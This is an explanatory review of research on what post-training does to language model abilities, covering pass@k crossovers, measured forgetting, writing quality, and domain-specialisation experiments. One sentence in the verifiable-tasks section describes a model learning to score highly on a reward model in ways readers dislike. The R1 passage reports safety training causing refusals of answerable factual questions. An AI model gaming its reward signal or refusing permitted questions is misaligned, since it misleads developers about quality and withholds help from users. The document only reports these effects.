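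This explains why unsolved problems stay unsolved, but not why a model stops solving problems it could solve before. The ideal RLVR target described earlier raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem the base model can solve at all. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, shows how losses can still arise when problems share solution strategies. For example, if one strategy solves 80 problems and another solves only the remaining 20, training favours the first because it earns rewards more often. Single-attempt accuracy rises, but the chance of solving the other 20 falls. Liu proves that such a loss is unavoidable if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem. The loss can be avoided if a more general strategy can replace the others. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning teaching a new one.

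*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) found that real losses are concentrated in a few problems. A base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After a long course of reinforcement learning, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models with a real crossover, the loss came from 2% to 3% of problems, on which the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's own most common mistake. On most of these problems, the trained model still failed after being given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, so the losses are hard to describe as only a change in the model's default behavior.

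### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right on each attempt and a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. The paper compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using another language model to check each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up as k increased, as usual. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training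 problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics problems and answers in other forms.

Guessing probably inflates the base model's scores on AIME, but it can't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their check on AIME covered only about six problems per model, too few to rule out guessing as the explanation there. Wen and colleagues' result is also limited, because it rests on one pair of models and an automated judge that makes mistakes.

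Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong and base models often run out first. Chen Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. There was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an apparent one at 16,000 that could have been chance, and a clear one at 32,000. At the shortest limit, the base model had failed problems that it could solve with more tokens.

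Many published crossovers are also weaker than their graphs suggest. Of nine public models that Chen Yang tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one narrowly met a statistical standard for a real crossover. That group included four models from Yue and colleagues' study, three of which failed to meet it. A cleaner test used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens:

| Trained model | Lead over base at 1 attempt (points) | Lead at 128 attempts (points) |
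|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Only the two smaller models had statistically clear losses. There were just two models of each size, and the training recipes differed, so the results can't establish that size caused the difference.

### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 training recipe from Nvidia, is the main evidence that longer training extends a model's range. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task, so they trained a small reasoning model for much longer on varied problems. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a newer version. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises their results as lasting expansion on some difficult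 coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

Four of ProRL's developers later took part in a less favorable test of its released models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave the models up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model solved. Chance could explain some changes in each direction, but not more than three times as many losses as gains. Errors by the answer checker might favor the starting model, whose answers are more varied.

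The results differed sharply by task. On one hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. Longer training can therefore extend a model's range on some tasks, but in this case the losses on other tasks were larger.

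Wu and colleagues also compared training methods using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning beat SFT with one attempt, by 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%. Similarly, in Chen Yang's own training runs, four models trained with GRPO fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while one trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout.

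### Teaching at the edge of a model's ability

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues addressed the missing reward signal. They sampled 256 solutions to each training problem to find the problems that a model rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the model on these solutions with SFT, then on problems of suitable difficulty with GRPO, and repeated the process three times.

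Across five models, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, 226 of 538 previously unsolved test problems became solvable. That count is approximate, because for one model the study lists 86 unsolved problems but its published percentages imply 53.

The experiment shows that a few dozen examples can give reinforcement learning a starting point, but the new solutions came partly from a teacher. The starting scores also look too low. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts, although Wen and colleagues had found the same model good enough to check AIME solutions. A tight token limit or an unsuitable prompt may have lowered its scores. If so, some of the improvement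 would come from learning to finish answers in the required form.

### What decides the outcome

In October 2026, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* still described the question as under active debate. Recent experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do when the training starts.

If a model already produces complete solutions in a reasonable number of attempts, training mostly makes them more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after RLVR. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to any score, after subtracting losses of the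 same kind. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from answering correctly more often.

A model may also have all the skills a solution needs but be unable to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned individual functions but never saw them combined. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the ability carried over to new settings. In Qu's own tests on three small models, however, reinforcement learning failed when the models never sampled a complete solution, even if they could carry out every step. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps beforehand made it work. If a model lacks the steps themselves, Qu expects that it will usually need to learn them from other data first.

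The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier stages of training. Qu cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised scores at both small and large k, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning narrowed the output. Skipping SFT doesn't always prevent narrowing, though, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study also skipped it and still narrowed.

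Whether a solution was "already in" the base model depends partly on what the phrase means. Wu and colleagues note that a language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so even a proof that nobody has written is technically within its range. The practical question is how many attempts the model would need. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the view that trained models only repeat what a base model readily produces. Those systems also relied on long searches and proof checkers, so we can't tell from their success how much reinforcement learning contributed.

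### Breadth within one field

Pass@k measures breadth within a field, such as how many competition problems a model can solve within k attempts. On this measure, several RLVR models lost a few percent of problems but gave much better first answers. Most users would accept that tradeoff, but someone who can check answers automatically and run thousands of attempts might prefer the base model.

The same scores provide almost no information about breadth across fields. A model could lose the ability to solve 3% of its competition problems and still write French and fiction as well as before, or it could solve more problems than ever and get worse at chemistry. Shan Yang's study goes slightly beyond the training field by testing mathematics-trained models on physics problems. Of the training recipes that stated their data mix, all but one contained at most about 1% physics. All sixteen models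 whose starting versions already finished nearly all their answers became more reliable on physics. But physics problems need much of the same algebra, so this result is a poor guide to more distant subjects, where reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting.

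## Released models compared before and after post-training

OpenAI gave GPT-4's base model and its RLHF post-trained version the same exams in many fields. According to its March 2023 technical report, the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of exams such as the SAT, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

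The same report did find a change in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. On part of MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before RLHF to 7.4 afterwards.

A model's average score can stay steady even if it gets worse at some tasks, because equal losses and gains cancel out. Several generations after GPT-4, people still cite steady averages as evidence that a model has lost nothing. InstructGPT's declines on public benchmarks, a year before GPT-4, were visible only because they were larger than the gains.

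### Counting individual answers

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compare answers question by question. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable, since remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They measure forgetting as the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting, so a model that scores 60% before and after post-training could have gone from right to wrong on as many as 40% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 40%.

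The study tested nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sub-benchmarks, running each test at least three times. When Qwen's 14-billion-parameter coding model went through instruction tuning, 8.9% of its answers went from right to wrong and 8.6% went from wrong to right. Its average score barely moved, although more than a sixth of its answers had changed.

Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so some of the changes are due to chance. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either can answer a question or picks at random among the k options. They therefore expect k − 1 wrong guesses for every correct one. If a model gets 80% right on a four-option test, the 20% it gets wrong imply that about 6.7% were correct guesses, which leaves about 73% that it could answer without guessing.

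Luck alone makes an answer look forgotten when the old model guesses correctly and the new one guesses wrongly. The expected share of such questions is

chance flips = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2%, which reduces raw forgetting from 10% to 8%. In both the published paper and the 2025 version, Harmon and colleagues give the result for this example as about 6%, which doesn't follow from their formula. Raw forgetting is 10% here only if no question went from wrong to right. If 5% of questions did, 15% must have gone from right to wrong.

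Luck produces the same expected number of flips in each direction, so the correction lowers forgetting and backward transfer equally.

The correction assumes that the two models guess independently, which is doubtful because a post-trained model inherits many of its base model's tendencies and may repeat its guess. In that case the correction removes too much. But it also misses some noise, because models often answer the same question correctly on only some attempts. A model that is right on half its attempts will go from right to wrong in a quarter of all pairs of attempts, even with no training in between.

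Harmon and colleagues checked for such noise by counting only the changes that appeared in two separate runs, and found much the same pattern. Their results for the reasoning model Intellect-2 give a rough idea of the remaining noise. Its last round of training seems to have hardly changed it, but it still lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. Weaker models probably have more noise than this, because there are more questions they answer correctly only some of the time.

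### Losses and gains by type of training

The table shows some of the results after correction for guessing, as percentages of all questions:

| Starting model | Trained model | Main training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Qwen2.5 Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | R1-Distill-Llama | Reasoning examples | 9.3 | 15.4 |
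| Qwen2.5 32B base | QwQ | Reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | LIMO | A small set of reasoning examples | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker3 | Reasoning in mixed fields | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Nemotron Code Reasoning | Reasoning about code | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | OpenMath2 | Mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10% and moderate if it is between 10% and 20%. By that standard, ordinary instruction tuning and broad reasoning training cause low to moderate forgetting, and in the examples above the models gain more correct answers than they lose.

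The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. On competition problems without answer options, QwQ gained 54.8% and lost 1.1%. R1-Distill-Llama gained 28.9% in logic and lost 4.8%. Instruction tuning alone gave the general Qwen models 16% to 19% more correct answers on multiple-choice mathematics, with losses of 4% to 8%.

Some of these gains come from differences in how the researchers tested the models. The base models received a few worked examples to teach them the answer format, while the post-trained models received only instructions. On MMLU, the post-trained models also reasoned before answering, which probably raised their scores, while the base models had to answer directly. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better instruction following.

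LIMO is a cleaner case because its starting model was already an assistant that could reason before answering. It still gained 32.6% on the competition problems after training on only about 800 examples. So some post-training can greatly improve a model's mathematics with little forgetting elsewhere, although the gain may again come from abilities the starting model rarely used.

### Culture and knowledge

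Forgetting was highest in Harmon and colleagues' culture and knowledge categories. Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 25.3% of its culture answers and gained 3.9%. In knowledge, it lost 20.6% and gained 10.8%. The general Qwen models lost between 12% and 17% in culture.

These category names are broader than what the tests measure. Culture consists of two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and choosing a film similar to some others. Knowledge includes general trivia, but also counting objects in a list and answering questions about children's stories. Most of the academic facts are in the liberal arts category and the science and technology category. Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 7.6% of answers and gained 9.8% in liberal arts, and lost 5.9% and gained 15.1% in science and technology.

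These results therefore don't show that instruction tuning removes a quarter of a model's cultural knowledge. The difference in prompts could also explain part of the peak, because what counts as a "similar" film is partly a matter of convention, and only the base models' prompts included examples.

### Specialists

After continued pretraining on code, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter base model lost 7.6% of answers and gained 6.2%. After continued pretraining on mathematics, it lost 12.9% and gained 6.3%. Both specialized models were still base models, so they received the same kind of prompt as the original, which makes this comparison fairer than most of the others.

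The mathematics model lost most in the liberal arts, where 20.0% of answers went from right to wrong and only 1.6% the other way. Two separate groups then trained it further, with very different results. Here are the shares of questions that each model seems to know, after the correction for guessing:

| Model | Liberal arts | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 74.2 | 56.5 |
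| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained further on mathematics | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct, from Qwen2.5-Math | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, from Qwen2.5-Math | 56.2 | 59.3 |

Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math Instruct often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages, so its apparent loss of two thirds of the original model's liberal arts knowledge may partly reflect these failures. R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek trained on broader examples from its much larger R1 model, did better in both subjects than the mathematics model it came from. This suggests that much of the missing knowledge was still there, though R1's examples may also have retaught some of it, and reasoning before answering would help in any case.

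Other narrowly specialized models failed partly because of how they formatted their answers. Some of the coding models answered with a number when the options were lettered, or put the answer in a variable and printed it with Python. When Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find such answers, the most extreme losses shrank but the overall pattern stayed the same. Forgetting also looked much larger when they gave coding base models a chat prompt without examples than it did with examples. Formatting failures make a model less useful, but it may still have the relevant knowledge.

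The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than its subject alone. OpenThinker3 and the Nemotron coding model started from the same assistant and both learned to reason, but the coding model forgot twice as much. The gap is even larger between R1-Distill-Llama and OpenMath2, which share a base model. These models also differ in the amount and quality of their data, so the comparisons can't show that breadth caused the difference. Controlled experiments that train specialist models can test that directly.

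Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained with SFT and those trained with reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the training method doesn't affect forgetting, because the two groups of models had different starting points and data.

### Model size

Larger models usually forget less. Between 3 and 32 billion parameters, forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5% to 6.7% in the general Qwen models and from 13.0% to 8.4% in the coding ones. But forgetting did not fall steadily with size after continued pretraining on code, when the four sizes of Qwen forgot 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% of answers. In the knowledge category, the 14-billion-parameter assistant forgot more than three times as much as the smallest.

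Part of this irregularity arises because larger models start with more correct answers to lose. Forgetting after instruction tuning, as a share of the answers the starting model got right, fell from 17% in the smallest general Qwen model to 9% in the largest. The loss from continued pretraining on code, measured the same way, also fell steadily, from 13% to 9%.

### Distance between the weights

For three pairs of models, Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of a post-trained model with those of the model it came from, to try to recover what it had forgotten. This might work if post-training made only a shallow change. Averaging helped slightly for the first OpenThinker model but did harm for the other two. The average of OpenThinker3 and its starting model often repeated words or numbers without ever giving an answer.

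They suspect that averaging fails when the two sets of weights are far apart. Training changed the weights by 1.8% in the first OpenThinker, about 20% in OpenThinker3 and 87% in Qwen's coding model. These percentages are the length of the change vector divided by the length of the original weight vector.

But how much a network changed was a poor guide to how much it forgot. The first OpenThinker lost 12.6% of its starting model's answers after a change of 1.8%, while OpenThinker3 lost 8.4% after a change eleven times as large. The coding model, which had changed the most, lost the least.

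### GPT-5.2 and the quality of writing

Harmon and colleagues used only questions with checkable answers, so their results don't cover bad writing, the most common complaint about recent products. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that one model had this problem.

In *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, a YouTube livestream for developers announced for 26 January (ASCII.jp, 2026), Altman was asked about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* (2026), he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected one thing for another.

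This is good evidence that many users, and OpenAI itself, thought GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5. Altman described a decision about what his staff worked on, so it doesn't prove that training on code damages prose. If few people at a company collect writing examples or judge drafts, the writing can get worse even if learning to code doesn't interfere with writing inside the network.

The two models differ in more than their post-training. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. OpenAI promoted it for natural conversation and help with writing, and GPT-5.2 for professional work such as spreadsheets, presentations and code. The company hasn't published either model's size or pretraining data, so outsiders can't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of other differences. A proper test would be to train copies of one base model with and without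 the extra coding training, then ask readers to compare their prose without knowing which was which.

OpenAI's next releases suggest that the problem was fixable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026) relays many users' reports that the model's writing had improved a lot. It also quotes the research group Epoch AI on GPT-5.4's new record on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. If the users are right, OpenAI improved writing and mathematics together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes a customer's praise for that model's writing, but this is advertising, and the praise was for reports on software tests.

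Others think the decline is lasting. In Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list of companies the investment firm would like to fund, partner Jared Friedman writes that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He blames the reward signals that make models good at code, which he says "actively flatten voice and style", but he gives no data.

Fogarty (2026), in "Is AI getting *worse* at writing?", quotes this passage and mentions a small measurement by a company called Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found that the newer ones used "I'd" in far more of their answers. Counts like this show that the default style has changed, but not whether the models could still write in the old one.

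A company can also withdraw a skill by policy. In July 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *ChatGPT突发封杀令！全球AI写手一夜断粮*, reported that ChatGPT had begun to refuse requests to imitate named authors. Journalists had tested it with Stephen King, Amy Tan and even Charles Dickens. ChatGPT would still follow a description of stylistic features, such as pace or the amount of dialogue. A refusal is not evidence that the model has lost the ability to imitate Dickens, though a novelist whose usual prompt stops working may well conclude that the model has got worse.

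### DeepSeek-R1 and V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a better comparison, because it built its reasoning model R1 and its general assistant V3 on the same base model. Its January 2025 paper on R1 reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 39.2% for V3 to 79.8% for R1. It also lists tasks on which R1 fell short of V3:

- calling external functions, such as a weather service
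- conversations over several turns
- complex role-playing
- output in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read

DeepSeek added that R1 sometimes mixed languages when the user wrote in neither Chinese nor English, and that worked examples in the prompt made its answers worse. R1 was hardly better than V3 at software engineering, because the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on those tasks.

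Pretraining and size can't explain these differences. But V3 had also been post-trained, so the list compares two kinds of post-training and shows little about what either model lost relative to its base. R1 may never have learned some of the skills that V3's post-training taught. The version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 supported function calls and JSON, so at least two of the gaps closed quickly.

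On one test of factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7% and V3 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score mainly to safety training, which made it refuse some of the questions. Without that training, R1 would have scored over 70%, so it had retained the knowledge to answer questions that it refused.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The complaints about GPT-5.2 and R1 fit a wider pattern. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A program passes its tests or fails them, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward that is easy to compute. Nobody has an equally reliable automatic test for a good short story. Developers can train a reward model on readers' preferences, but a language model may learn to get high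 scores from the reward model in ways that readers don't like.

The gap between a model's skills can grow even while all of them improve. If its coding score rises from 50 to 90 and its writing score rises from 60 to 65, the model has become more lopsided but better at both. ifeng's article makes the stronger claim that writing ability now depends on what models learned in pretraining, and may even decline as developers optimise for other fields. The lack of a reward for writing explains why it would improve slowly, but for it to decline, training on code would also have to interfere with it, or developers would have to stop maintaining it.

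R1's results count against the idea that such interference is inevitable. Most of its reinforcement learning was on problems with checkable answers, yet its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 87.6%, against 70.0% for V3. AlpacaEval 2 tests general chat, including writing tasks, with a language model as the judge. R1's training also included about 200,000 examples from outside reasoning, some of them writing, and these may have preserved the quality of its prose.

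Altman expects the gap to close. In Stellar Moments' (2026) summary of the town hall, he calls intelligence "a surprisingly fungible thing" and argues that even a model built for coding should write well. By good writing he means clear thought rather than beautiful prose. Clear explanation may well improve along with reasoning, since a confused proof is hard to explain. It is less obvious why better reasoning would help a model write a convincing bully character or a funny obituary.

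## Experiments that specialise a model in one domain

Released models differ in too many ways for researchers to tell why one forgot more than another. Researchers can get closer to the cause by training a model on a single field with a recipe they control, then testing it outside that field. They can also compare what the model lost with what it gained.

### Law and medicine

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on legal or medical data. The SFT data contained 60,000 examples and the preference data for DPO contained 126,000, and at least half of each dataset was general. All seven models were already assistants, so the experiment shows what specialisation does to a post-trained model rather than to a base model.

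The paper's test suite, also called CapTrack, sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, solving mathematics problems and working in several languages. WILL covers what it does by default, including whether it answers at all, how long its answers are and how it formats them. HOW covers the way it carries out instructions, including whether it produces a required format, calls tools correctly and keeps to what it agreed earlier in a conversation. Results are percentage changes from the starting score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%.

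Specialising the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in law lowered its score on multilingual tests by 16.4%. Tests of knowledge and instruction following did not show this loss. The model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval.

The model gained almost nothing in law in return. This table shows the percentage change on LegalBench, a collection of tasks such as interpreting statutes and analysing contracts:

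| Model | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | +3.2 | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | +1.2 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.6 | +15.4 | +18.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.2 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 |

LegalBench may not measure some of what the model gained from training, and 30,000 legal examples may have added little to a model that was already strong. Still, a law firm that paid to train the 80-billion-parameter model this way would have ended up with one that was worse in other languages and not measurably better on LegalBench.

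Medical training produced larger gains. After SFT, the same Qwen model did 40% better at classifying causal claims in biomedical text. Some of the gains are too large to reflect medical knowledge, though. The smallest Gemma model improved by 350% on this test, so it must have started at about 22% or lower, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among the four answers. Training had probably taught it which labels to use.

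SFT also made the models' advice to patients less appealing. A language model compared answers from before and after training and preferred the SFT versions only 9% to 42% of the time. After further training with DPO, all seven models beat their starting versions. This is unsurprising, since the preference data explicitly rewarded good medical advice.

The largest changes were in default behaviour. The table shows some of the percentage changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over each family:

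| Behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Main points covered | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Following explicit instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

A lawyer might welcome shorter answers with fewer emojis, and Thede and colleagues agree that such changes aren't always harmful. Leaving out more of the main points is harder to defend. The biggest drop in this group, 55% for Gemma, was in how often the model attempted an answer instead of refusing when the question had been cut off the end of the prompt. Refusing is arguably sensible in that case, so the drop may not be a loss.

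Many models whose default behaviour changed a lot kept their scores on the CAN tests, which suggests that they had not lost the underlying abilities. But after legal SFT, Gemma's knowledge and skills scores fell by 11.3%, mainly in mathematics and code, and Llama's multilingual scores fell by up to 29.4%. DPO did much less damage than SFT (see the next section).

### Small models for financial decisions

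Kumar (2026), in *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance*, trained nine models to choose among fixed options and give a probability for each, without writing any text. Policy training used 1,857 questions that asked the models to apply a stated rule, for example to decide whether a trade met certain thresholds. Outcome training used 15,640 questions about how a share price would move over the next 1 to 21 trading days. Kumar then tested these specialists on general decision questions and compared them with generalist models of the same size, trained on 14,576 such questions.

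The table gives accuracy before and after training as percentages, and each specialist's gap from the generalist in percentage points:

| Parameters | Policy accuracy | Gap after policy training | Outcome accuracy | Gap after outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 38 → 99.5 | −23.3 | 30 → 37 | −45.3 |
| 0.9 billion | 39 → 99.2 | −20.8 | 32 → 37 | −44.3 |
| 2 billion | 59 → 100 | −17.5 | 30 → 38 | −40.0 |
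| 3.7 billion | 56 → 100 | −13.9 | 29 → 38 | −37.6 |
| 27 billion | 81 → 100 | −8.7 | 30 → 38 | −14.5 |

Policy training taught the models to apply rules almost perfectly. Outcome training achieved far less. The models scored 38%, the same as a simple table of how often each answer had been right in the past. They had learned these frequencies and reported their uncertainty fairly accurately, but they couldn't tell which shares would rise.

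The gaps don't directly measure forgetting, because the generalists had practised on the same kind of question as the test and the specialists hadn't. A separate collection of 764 decision questions gives a fairer comparison. At 2 billion parameters, the policy specialists averaged 61.9% on it and the generalist 64.9%, a gap of 3 points compared with about 18 on the main test. Most of the apparent damage from policy training at this size may therefore come from the specialists' lack of practice. The outcome specialists averaged only 46.1%. Lack of practice can't easily explain that, since the policy specialists hadn't practised on general questions either.

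Kumar also trained models with 2 and 3.7 billion parameters on all three sets together. The smaller model scored 81.4% on the general test, slightly above the generalist's 80.8%, and almost matched the specialists on policy and outcome questions. Three repeat runs at that size gave nearly the same result, and the larger model showed the same pattern. Mixed training therefore avoided most of the gap, at least at these two sizes. However, the mixture included the generalist's entire training set, so the model had been trained for every part of the main test. On the separate collection, mixed training averaged 62.5%, hardly better than policy training alone.

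### Training to imitate people

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides evidence that a model can lose breadth even when it is trained to imitate people rather than to act. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned base models on Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments used to train Centaur. The loss applied only to the participants' responses, so the models were trained only to predict what each person would do next.

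The training improved predictions of new participants' responses. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average log loss on these responses fell from 0.731 to 0.528, equivalent to raising the typical probability it assigned to a participant's actual response from 48% to 59%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, that probability rose from 52% to 60%.

Oh and Gobet then tested eight of the models on other abilities. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

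| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Planning, average of 14 tests | Language and reasoning, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −25 | −4 | −2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −15 | −7 | −1 |
| Qwen3 4B | −5 | −5 | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −17 | −6 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −12 | −5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −5 | −15 | −1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10 | −3 | 0 |

Six of the eight models lost a statistically significant amount of mathematical skill, and six became significantly worse at planning. Training a model to imitate people can therefore narrow it, just as training that rewards successful action can. In Oh and Gobet's tests, the models kept their ability to predict ordinary text. On two versions of LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy stayed within a point of the base model's or rose by up to 3 points.

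This training helped less on experiments it did not cover. On 18 new experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model's average loss fell from 0.87 to 0.79, a little over half the improvement on the experiments it was trained on. Some predictions became worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 0.28 to 0.63 on people's responses in the Stroop task, where they name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself.

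### What the cost depends on

Larger models often lose less, but the pattern is irregular. Among the Qwen3 models that Oh and Gobet trained, the one with 4 billion parameters lost less mathematical skill than those with 8 and 14 billion. The smallest Llama model lost less than the largest, perhaps because it had less to lose. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size except in citing sources, where smaller models forgot more. All three research teams used the same training recipe at every size. This isolates the effect of size about as well as released models allow, though models in the same family can still differ in pretraining.

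A large base model may already answer general decision questions well, which could explain why Kumar's results seem to show the strongest benefit of size. A specialist trained from that model would trail the generalist by less even if training damaged large and small models equally.

The effect of the amount of narrow data is harder to assess. Kumar's outcome set was more than eight times as large as the policy set, and training on it produced gaps about 2.3 times as large on average. But the two sets also differ in subject, difficulty and noise, since a rule gives an exact answer while share prices are nearly unpredictable, so Kumar calls the link an association. Oh and Gobet varied the amount of training data, but they measured the loss of other abilities only after training on all of it.

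Training for longer on the same data is a cleaner test because it isolates the effect of training length. When Kumar gave the generalists a second pass through their training set, their confidence became less well calibrated on the separate collection in eight of nine cases, although their accuracy on the main test usually rose. But the training was broad and the harm was to calibration, so this result is weak evidence about how many narrow examples a model can safely be trained on.

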